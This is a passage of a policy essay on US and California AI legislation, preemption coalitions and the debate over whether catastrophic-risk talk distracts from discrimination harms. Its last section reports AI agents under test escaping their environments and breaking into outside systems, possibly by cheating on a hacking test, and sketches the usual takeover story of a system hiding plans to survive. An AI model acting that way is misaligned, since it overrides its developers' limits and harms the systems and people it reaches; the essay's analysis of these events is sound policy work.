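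- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Summaries of the law sometimes get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* misstates the casualty figure as "50 or more" and lists the dangerous acts as alternatives to the casualties. The statute requires both the harm and the act.

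Nobody died or suffered serious injury because of the hiring software, so only the property test could apply. Losses of $25,000 for each of the 40,000 applicants would total $1 billion, and someone who missed out on a year's pay could easily have lost more than that. But wages from a job that a person never had are probably not property, and 40,000 decisions spread over months are hardly a single incident. Even if a court counted the wages as property and the decisions as one incident, sorting job applications is not on the list of dangerous acts, no matter how many people are rejected.

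If a chatbot running on a frontier model contributes to a teenager's death, that one death is far below the threshold. Fifty-one deaths after separate conversations would probably not meet it either, because they wouldn't be a single incident and encouraging suicide isn't one of the listed crimes.

However, the death might count as a critical safety incident, since that term also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", even to one person. The statute doesn't define loss of control. A family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control when it ignores its developer's safeguards. The developer would answer that the phrase refers to a model escaping human command, not to one giving terrible advice in an ordinary conversation. The developer's reading seems more natural given the rest of the law, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

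| Duty or remedy | Hiring software | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report | Already required, but need not cover bias | Already required, but need not cover self-harm |
| Incident report under SB 53 | No | Probably not |
| SB 53's own whistleblower protection | Not for reporting bias | Not for reporting this danger alone |
| Other legal routes | Discrimination law | SB 243, if a violation caused the injury; product liability |

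The teenager's family would therefore have a better chance under SB 243 than under SB 53. They would have to show that the operator broke the law, for instance by having no suicide protocol, and that the violation led to the injury. An operator that followed an adequate protocol might have complied with the law even though the child died. SB 1119 gives families more grounds for a claim because it also requires alerts to parents and prohibits some harmful outputs.

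### What the joint bills leave out

The 40,000 applicants get almost nothing from either kind of law, which is the main complaint from people who work on discrimination. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar criticism of Senator Mark Kelly's AI plan in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. Kelly wanted to earn public trust in AI, and Venzke wished he had stressed that "discriminatory harms are part of public trust". Venzke preferred Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, which would ban discriminatory algorithms and require companies to test them before use and every year after that.

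Two of the chatbot bills, the SAFE KIDS Act and the June 2026 version of SB 1119, list unlawful discrimination among the harms that companies must assess. But both bills concern chatbots and children, and the federal bill excludes software that can handle only a narrow purpose. Their discrimination clauses would not help a 17-year-old rejected for a summer job by hiring software.

One reply is that transparency was never supposed to be enough. In June 2026 a coalition that included child-safety groups, unions, the civil-rights organisation UnidosUS and the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a federal bill that would restrict state AI laws. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces the letter. The signatories thought the bill's transparency rules were worth having, but wrote that they "would not require a single company to actually make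 its product safe". One paragraph of the letter covers biased hiring, chatbots that sexualise children and AI systems that could help make biological weapons.

Another reply is that supporters can address discrimination in other bills. SEIU supported SB 53 in the same year that its California branch sponsored AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, so supporting frontier safety didn't stop the union from working against biased software. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" among the incidents the government would evaluate. That definition of AI risk is broader than SB 53's, though a federal evaluation would not restore anyone's lost job.

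Separate bills have worked better for children than for job applicants. Bauer-Kahan worked on both AB 1018, which died, and SB 1119, which only four legislators voted against in the same session. The simpler explanation is that a wide range of businesses opposed AB 1018, while SB 1119 affects companies that run chatbots, one of which supported it. A critic could instead suspect that the chatbot bill used up her colleagues' willingness to regulate AI. In that case, work on one present harm, rather than AGI forecasts, displaced work on another.

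### Child safety as a vehicle for other aims

Some critics think companies support child-safety bills in order to weaken them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot rules. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 is open to the same suspicion, since the bill grew out of the ballot measure the company had helped write.

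The advocates who opposed that measure showed that they wouldn't accept just any agreement between a company and a children's charity. They forced the issue back into the legislature, where other groups could ask for changes in public. The final law kept independent audits and a right for families to sue, although TechNet had objected to both. The result doesn't look like a law the industry wrote for itself, though OpenAI may well have preferred SB 1119 to AB 1064.

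Other critics fear that child safety gives politicians an excuse to control what people read and say. Alex Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank whose researcher Hodan Omaar had opposed doomsday talk at the Senate forum. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns of "moral panic" and objects to age checks and blanket bans, which she thinks legislators have copied from ineffective social media rules. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

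Age checks affect adults as well. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, a company would have to treat every user as a child until it had verified that they weren't. To limit the loss of privacy, the bill would forbid companies to use age data for anything else or keep it longer than necessary. That partly addresses the privacy objection, but adults would still have to let a company estimate or verify their age before they could use a chatbot without the children's restrictions.

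Legislators who support the bills have also defended them against free-speech objections. Blumenthal told his committee to expect companies to bring up the First Amendment, and urged colleagues to listen to the parents instead. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee argued that a language model produces words without expressing any particular person's message, so the state can restrict its output more freely than a human's speech. They admitted that the courts were only beginning to consider the question.

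AI safety groups could have their own reasons for supporting these bills. The chatbot bills include risk assessments, incident reports and audits, which these groups also want for frontier models. These measures are often stronger than those in SB 53, which doesn't require independent audits. The committee's staff suggested matching SB 1119's audit rules to those in the two 2026 bills on outside reviews of AI, including reviews of the largest models.

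This wouldn't make the groups' support dishonest. Encode has openly backed both kinds of bill, and it asked for stronger protection for children when it could have accepted the audit rules alone. Child-safety groups would have more reason to complain if their allies gave up families' right to sue in exchange for more testing of frontier models.

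## When do civil-rights and AI-safety groups act together in Congress, and when do they part?

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. The ban would have blocked rules on both biased hiring software and frontier models, so people who disagreed about AGI had a common reason to oppose it.

### The ten-year moratorium

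The provision covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans had put it in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee revised it so that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money.

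A week later the Leadership Conference, Maya Wiley's civil-rights coalition, asked senators to remove the ban, as reported in Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Sixty organisations signed the request, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union. They warned that the ban would make Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination unenforceable, along with state requirements to test face-recognition software. They also feared that companies would use the ban to resist ordinary civil-rights laws whenever software had made the decision. They didn't mention catastrophic risk or AGI, and no group known mainly for AI safety signed.

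On 25 June, a broader coalition of more than 140 organisations sent the Senate a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The Leadership Conference signed again, as did DAIR, the institute whose founder had answered the pause letter. This time Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on frontier safety, joined them from the AI-safety side. The signatories listed harms ranging from software that helps set rents to AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. They expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that on this provision "we are united".

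Groups can unite more easily against a bill than for one. The signatories had to agree that states should remain free to regulate AI, but they didn't have to agree on which harm lawmakers should consider first.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip out the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Senators also faced pressure beyond the coalition letters. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, counted 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the opponents (Matsui (2025), in *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*).

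Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. More than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don't Ban State AI Laws*, and the text that negotiators released in December left preemption out. Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Wiley complained that the administration "just won't let their failed block on state and local AI laws die" (The Leadership Conference, 2025).

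### Who signed which letter

Opponents sent the Senate two more large coalition letters in 2026. On 4 February, shortly before the 30th anniversary of Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, thirty organisations argued that broad preemption would give AI companies a similar shield (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). On 18 June, more than 130 signatories opposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have paired some federal rules with limits on state law.

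| Organisation | Early June 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UnidosUS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Service Employees International Union | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DAIR | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
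| Encode | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, is the only organisation on all four lists. The two largest letters have similar numbers of signatories, but only about a third of those on the June 2026 letter also signed the letter of 25 June 2025. Many of the newcomers were parents' groups and organisations that fight sexual exploitation.

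The February letter addressed present harms such as workplace surveillance, deepfakes and risks to children, and didn't mention catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, signed it, but the large civil-rights organisations did not. Other signatories included several groups founded by bereaved parents and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

An organisation's failure to sign a letter is weak evidence that it disagrees, because it may not have received the letter in time or may have preferred to send its own. The Leadership Conference didn't sign the June 2026 letter, but a month later it told a commission of House Democrats to keep preemption out of federal AI legislation. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation may likewise have planned to respond to the Great American AI Act in other ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes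 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that at least one safety group separately criticised the draft for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

None of the four letters contained a dated forecast of AGI. The signatories of the June 2026 letter came closest when they objected to restricting states during "the most consequential years this technology will ever have". A three-year freeze on state laws looks worse to someone who expects AGI in 2028 rather than 2060, because it would cover the years that matter most. In this fight, expecting AGI soon therefore gave people a reason to defend state laws, including those against discrimination.

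### The bargain that could divide them

Civil-rights and AI-safety groups both opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which offered neither of them anything. A bill that limits state law in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk is harder for them to oppose together, because AI-safety groups want those rules.

Suppose Congress considered a bill that required every frontier developer to submit to independent testing but barred states from regulating AI. A safety group might support it, because the bill would replace California's SB 53 with a stronger law that covered the whole country. A fair-housing group would lose state laws on tenant-screening software and gain nothing, since tests for bioweapons don't show whether software discriminates against Black tenants.

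Both camps have suggested they could accept preemption on some terms. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, Wiley refused to support a ban on local protections "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of". The signatories of the June 2026 letter, including Check My Ads, wanted Congress to offer far stronger protections than the states do on every subject where it overrides state law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI, thought that if Congress preempted state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". The camps differ over what Congress would have to offer, since Wiley's terms include protection against discrimination and a frontier-safety bill could satisfy Purser without it.

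A narrower bargain, in which Congress overrode only state frontier-safety laws, would leave the fair-housing group's state laws in place but could still weaken the group's position. AI companies badly want a single national standard, so preemption is one of the few things Congress can offer them in return for accepting new duties. If Democrats agree to preemption in exchange for rules on bioweapons, they will have less to offer later for rules on bias. Concern about catastrophe could more plausibly displace protections against bias in this way than by reducing the number of hearings on them, though only if Democrats had a realistic chance of getting those protections in the first place.

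### What the proposals would have done

Members of Congress and one AI company produced four versions of the bargain in five months.

| Proposal | Main federal rules | State laws it would override | State anti-discrimination laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Large developers write risk plans and report serious incidents | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Rules on using AI survive; duties on developers are at risk |
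| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | New duties on developers about disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks | Mostly survive |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluations; a court can block a model | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Probably survive |

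Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The bill would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States could still have made rules on how people deploy or use AI, and enforced laws that apply to everyone, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

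Opponents thought the distinction between development and use would fail in court. They wrote that the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to, so a rule about what a model may do becomes a rule about development. They made the same argument about "an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race". A company wouldn't have to win such a case, because a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than face years of litigation.

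The argument is stronger for bioweapons than for loans. A bank can check its approvals for bias and stop using a biased program without retraining any model, and the draft would have let states require that. But some anti-discrimination laws, including Colorado's 2024 law, put duties on the companies that build decision software as well as on the businesses that use it. A company could plausibly have attacked the duties on developers as regulation of development.

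### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of their draft about catastrophic risk into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of those Democrats, Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil-society advocates with improving the bill, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

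The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Once a developer reaches $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must have a government-licensed verifier judge whether it has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk.

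Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, or stop its training, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day. These powers go well beyond SB 53. But the act takes its definition of catastrophe almost word for word from that law, so it would not help the 40,000 job applicants in the earlier example.

The override is much narrower than the one in the June draft. States couldn't impose new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of it, or report incidents. They could still apply civil-rights, consumer-protection and privacy laws to businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI.

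A state law requiring vendors of hiring software to test it for bias should survive, since bias isn't a catastrophic risk under the bill. But the clause that protects civil-rights laws applies only if a state places no substantive duties on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release", so a vendor could claim that Congress meant to spare developers from bias tests too. The better reading is that the clause lists examples of what states may still do and doesn't extend the ban beyond its three areas. Still, opponents of the June draft had warned about this kind of lawsuit.

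The section on incident reports is also loosely worded. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to catastrophic ones. If a state required developers to report discriminatory failures, a company might try to escape the requirement by describing those failures as safety incidents.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, whereas the override in the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Under the Act, civil-rights groups would lose few state laws directly, but they would have to accept a permanent federal limit on state power and would gain no new protection against bias. Safety groups would lose the laws they had won in California, New York and Illinois but gain a stronger federal law.

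A week before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, The Leadership Conference (2026) told the House Democrats' AI commission that it wanted federal legislation with mandatory bias testing, privacy protections, strong enforcement and no preemption. It also wanted Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law, which would make a company answerable for software that disadvantages a group without a good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The FRONTIER Act has strong enforcement, but only for catastrophic risk, and it meets none of the other demands.

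The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee, with no further action.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a frontier-safety bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators hadn't published a text, so the details come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

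The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophe. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The bill would also override state AI laws, but without a text, nobody outside the talks could tell whether that meant only laws like SB 53 or also laws on biased decisions. The answer would probably determine whether civil-rights groups could accept the bill.

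AI companies and public advocacy groups were already sending comments to Senate staff, Semafor reported. But on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee wouldn't act before the November election. Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement and said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That would leave lawmakers only until early January 2027, when this Congress ends.

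Politico then published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's version would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft they would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department couldn't issue an emergency order under the draft. It would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm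 the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft would override much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act would, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim did credit the draft with better rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

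Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

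Discrimination hardly came up in this quarrel, which set safety advocates against Anthropic, a company that had long presented itself as their ally. Hashim treated the FRONTIER Act as the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, even though that bill would also override state safety laws. Some safety advocates are evidently willing to consider overriding state laws and object mainly to getting too little in return.

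Hashim's argument also relied on something close to a dated forecast, a statement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that AI might become able to build its own successors without human help in 2027. Hashim argued that a company with that expectation should not propose a law that regulators couldn't update. A critic of AGI forecasts could reach the same conclusion because such a law also handles unforeseen present harms badly.

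### The civil-rights bills that stalled

During these negotiations, the main federal bill against algorithmic discrimination did not advance. The AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356 in the House and S. 3308 in the Senate) would ban discriminatory algorithms and let people sue companies that violated their rights. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed two Democrats, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ed Markey, as the bill's lead sponsors and its status as still "Introduced."

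When the Senate Commerce Committee advanced its child-safety bills on 5 August, eight civil-rights organisations called the meeting a "missed opportunity" in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026). They welcomed some action on privacy, but wrote that "guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails" and objected that the bills protected only users under 18.

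The statement resembles the distraction argument, but the civil-rights groups complained that lawmakers had dealt with one present harm and ignored another. They blamed Cruz and other committee members for disregarding their constituents, and did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

They also cited a poll by the Leadership Conference's technology center. Three-quarters of respondents wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems don't discriminate, and support was strong in both parties. An advocacy group's own poll deserves some caution, and people often support a rule in a survey without basing their vote on it. Still, the poll gives no sign that warnings about extinction had made the public indifferent to bias, which is consistent with the Zurich experiments.

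Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The account of the talks suggests that the markup would probably have dealt with catastrophic risk. If so, a present harm displaced frontier safety from the committee's schedule, the reverse of what critics feared.

Party politics explains the fate of child-safety, frontier-safety and civil-rights bills better than AGI forecasts do. Child-safety bills had sponsors from both parties, and several got through committee. Frontier-safety proposals also attracted members of both parties, and the majority leader joined the talks. The AI Civil Rights Act had Democratic lead sponsors in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz chaired a committee that would be central to any AI bill. He would have been very unlikely to advance the act even if nobody had ever predicted AGI.

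The parties also disagree about disparate-impact liability itself, and more committee time would not settle that. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon it as far as they could, while the Leadership Conference wants Congress to guarantee it.

Lobbying probably contributed, since businesses usually dislike bills that let individuals sue them, and they fought similar liability in California. But its influence is harder to see at this stage, because lobbyists don't have to do much to stop a bill that the majority doesn't intend to take up. It would be easier to measure if the bill reached a markup and someone proposed removing the right to sue.

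A critic could reply that bipartisan support is part of the problem. The focus on catastrophic risk may have let Republicans support some AI regulation without touching civil rights, and given Democrats a deal they could get. If so, concern about catastrophe changed which deals lawmakers thought worth pursuing. The best evidence for this would be an account of a Democrat dropping a demand for bias testing to keep Republicans in the frontier-safety talks. No such account has surfaced, though people rarely publicize such concessions.

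### The attack on Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk decision software to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was the clearest example of what civil-rights groups stood to lose from preemption, and the December 2025 executive order singled it out. President Trump argued that banning algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers in order to avoid unequal results for different groups.

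The order couldn't repeal a state law. Wiley said it relied on threats to sue states and take away their federal funding, and called its exceptions "hollow carveouts". The threats came at a bad time for Colorado. In a special session in August 2025, legislators had failed to agree on how to amend the law and had postponed its effective date from February to the end of June 2026.

The postponement came before the order, so the president can't have caused it. The governor had signed the law reluctantly and businesses had complained about it ever since, so there were reasons to want a delay without any forecast of AGI. The order's stated objection was that the law would distort what AI models tell people, which has nothing to do with how soon they might match human abilities. Hopes for AI may have mattered more than fears, since the administration presented state laws as an obstacle to American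 leadership in AI.

Colorado's experience suggests that a state anti-discrimination law can be at risk in its own state and in Washington at the same time, whatever happens to frontier-safety bills. It is therefore poor evidence for the distraction argument.

### Two letters in one week

On 14 September 2026 nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organisations wrote to John Thune, Chuck Schumer and the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about H.R. 3633, a digital-assets bill. One section would let regulators waive some of the usual laws for financial firms testing AI products. The signatories included the Leadership Conference, the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS.

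They feared that a lender could get an exemption from collecting data on borrowers' race, which would make discrimination almost impossible to detect. A firm might also avoid punishment even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully rejected Black applicants with credit as good as white applicants'. The reports to Congress couldn't name the firms taking part, so outsiders would struggle to find out who was running the experiments.

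Two days later another coalition sent Senate leaders a letter setting out its minimum terms for legislation on frontier AI safety. Common Cause, a watchdog group best known for its work on elections and government ethics, was the only organisation to sign both letters.

This could be a division of labor. Fair-lending lawyers know how a waiver could hide discrimination, and people who study frontier models know what a safety test should cover. Each group has a small staff and gains little by signing a letter on a subject it doesn't follow. Both letters went to the Senate during a busy September, so the two groups may have been working on different bills at the same time.

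Earlier letters support this explanation. Seven of the nine organisations on the finance letter, all but the Legal Defense Fund and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, had signed at least one of the big letters against preemption alongside an AI-safety group. Also in September, a disability-rights group, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) with Common Cause, the Alliance for Secure AI and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. The camps could still sign letters together when they shared a goal, in this case more openness from the White House.

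The finance letter also used an argument from AI safety. It cited recent cases of frontier models escaping from test environments as a reason not to suspend consumer protections during AI experiments. Its signatories probably would not have used that evidence if they saw catastrophic risk only as a distraction.

But the same two lists are also consistent with a split between civil-rights and safety groups. If civil-rights groups had helped set the minimum terms for frontier safety, they could have asked for a guarantee that state anti-discrimination laws would survive. With almost none of them on the list, senators could conclude that satisfying the safety groups was enough to pass a bill, and leave bias for another Congress. This could happen without anyone intending it, since negotiators tend to listen to the groups that take part.

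The lists alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict an overlap of about one. Drafts and emails would be more useful. They might show that civil-rights groups were invited but declined for lack of time, which would suggest a division of labor, or that safety groups refused a request for bias protections, which would suggest a split. The clearest test would come if senators offered strong federal rules on catastrophic risk in return for overriding state laws on biased decisions. Safety groups that rejected the offer would be giving up rules they badly wanted in order to protect their allies.

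## Does the argument still hold when advanced AI causes real incidents?

Critics of AGI talk have usually contrasted harms people can document with harms they can only imagine. That contrast became harder to draw in summer 2026, when AI agents under test at leading companies broke into outside systems. These were real cases of developers losing control of advanced systems.

### How lawmakers used the incidents

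On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 18 other House members asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that the break-ins might be "the canary in the coal mine" for something much worse. They also warned that AI could displace millions of workers, but didn't mention biased software.

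California's Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote New York's and Illinois's frontier-safety laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They asked AI companies for an independently verified agreement to slow down until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener). LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless".

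In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Both gave timeframes for extinction, not for the arrival of AGI. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the Senate's frontier-safety talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks. This is good evidence for the first step of the distraction argument, that such warnings lead lawmakers to spend more time on future AI, but it doesn't show how they would otherwise have spent that time.

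### Is the danger still hypothetical?

Janet Haven told senators in 2023 that claims about future AI threats were "unprovable and unfalsifiable". A year later NetChoice called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". Neither description now fits the claim that advanced agents can escape their developers' control. Both still fit the claim that AI could cause human extinction fairly well, since a break-in doesn't show that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, let alone kill everyone.

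Suppose a critic had put the chance that a company would lose control of AI with catastrophic results at one in 1,000. If break-ins like these are five times as likely in a world heading for that catastrophe as in one that isn't, the critic should raise that to about one in 200. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can take the incidents seriously and still expect no catastrophe.

The journalist Garrison Lovely called OpenAI's case a "massive, blaring warning shot", but thought people still needed to know what instructions the models had received. He wrote in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* that the instructions could show whether the models had taken a hacking test further than intended or had cheated in a more general way. General cheating would be stronger evidence that developers can't predict what their models will do.

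The incidents also set off an argument on the American left, which already disagreed about how seriously to take AI. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) had accused the left of refusing to engage with the technology's potential in *The left is missing out on AI*. By September, several left-wing writers were discussing that potential at length, and they mostly disagreed with one another.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour argues that extinction warnings depend on a confusion about goals. He thinks a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe it as pursuing a goal because that helps them predict its output, but the description doesn't cause anything. In the usual story of an AI takeover, a system acquires an unintended goal, works out that it must survive to achieve it, gathers resources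 and hides its plans. Seymour objects that this turns a description of regular behaviour into a motive.

This is a fair warning against loose talk about what machines want. But a chess program has no desire to win, and it still beats people by reliably choosing winning moves. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a company's systems harms the company even if the agent has no inner life. For control, it matters whether a system keeps taking steps that people have forbidden, and the incidents are evidence that some systems do.

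Leigh Phillips, a science writer who also comes from the left, accepts that the industry has exaggerated before. His best argument is that past exaggeration should lead people to examine each new warning rather than ignore it, because in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf eventually comes. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, adds that people can conclude that advanced AI could be very dangerous without finding extinction especially plausible. The governor of the Bank of England, for example, has warned of risks to the banking system.

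Branko Marcetic, another Jacobin writer, doesn't dismiss rogue agents either, but he argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI's mistakes are already dangerous enough. He cites a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear-weapons components, and military planes had taken off before officials realised the mistake and called off a plan to board the ship.

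In Marcetic's example, an ordinary error by an existing chatbot could have started a war between the United States and China. Such a war would be a catastrophe, but SB 53 probably wouldn't count the error as a catastrophic risk, because the chatbot did nothing on the law's list of dangerous acts. The definitions in frontier-safety bills leave out disasters that begin when people trust a bad answer, and evidence of rogue agents doesn't close that gap.

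Nicholas Grossman (2026) makes a similar point in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, published in the magazine Liberal Currents. He thinks existential risk deserves some attention, but that AI's problems often arise because people overrate the technology. If he is right, talk of superhuman machines could do harm by persuading officials that they don't need to check a machine's work, even if it distracts nobody. Promises that AI will be brilliant seem more likely to have that effect than warnings that nobody can control it.

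### Criti-hype and the companies' interests

Seymour and others call the extinction warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic can engage in it by believing a company's boasts about its product and reacting with terror instead of admiration. The product sounds just as powerful, which may help the company sell it.

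Calling a warning hype doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Someone has to check whether the warning is exaggerated first, because a warning that helps a company could still be true.

Seymour doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He asks why people would go on building something they think has a 10% chance of causing extinction. He answers that, for them, the risk itself justifies the work, because they believe worse people will build the machine if conscientious people don't build it first. Unlike the simpler theory of a cynical marketing campaign, this explains how sincere fear of AI can lead to more investment in it.

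Natasha Lennard's version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. That September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that whatever they believed, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harms people already know about. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms.

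The opposition was large enough for companies to want a diversion. By August, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centers and 14 other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. But the warnings could be convenient for companies without diverting lawmakers. To show displacement, Lennard would need a case in which the warnings weakened one of these campaigns, such as a legislator dropping a data-center bill to work on runaway agents.

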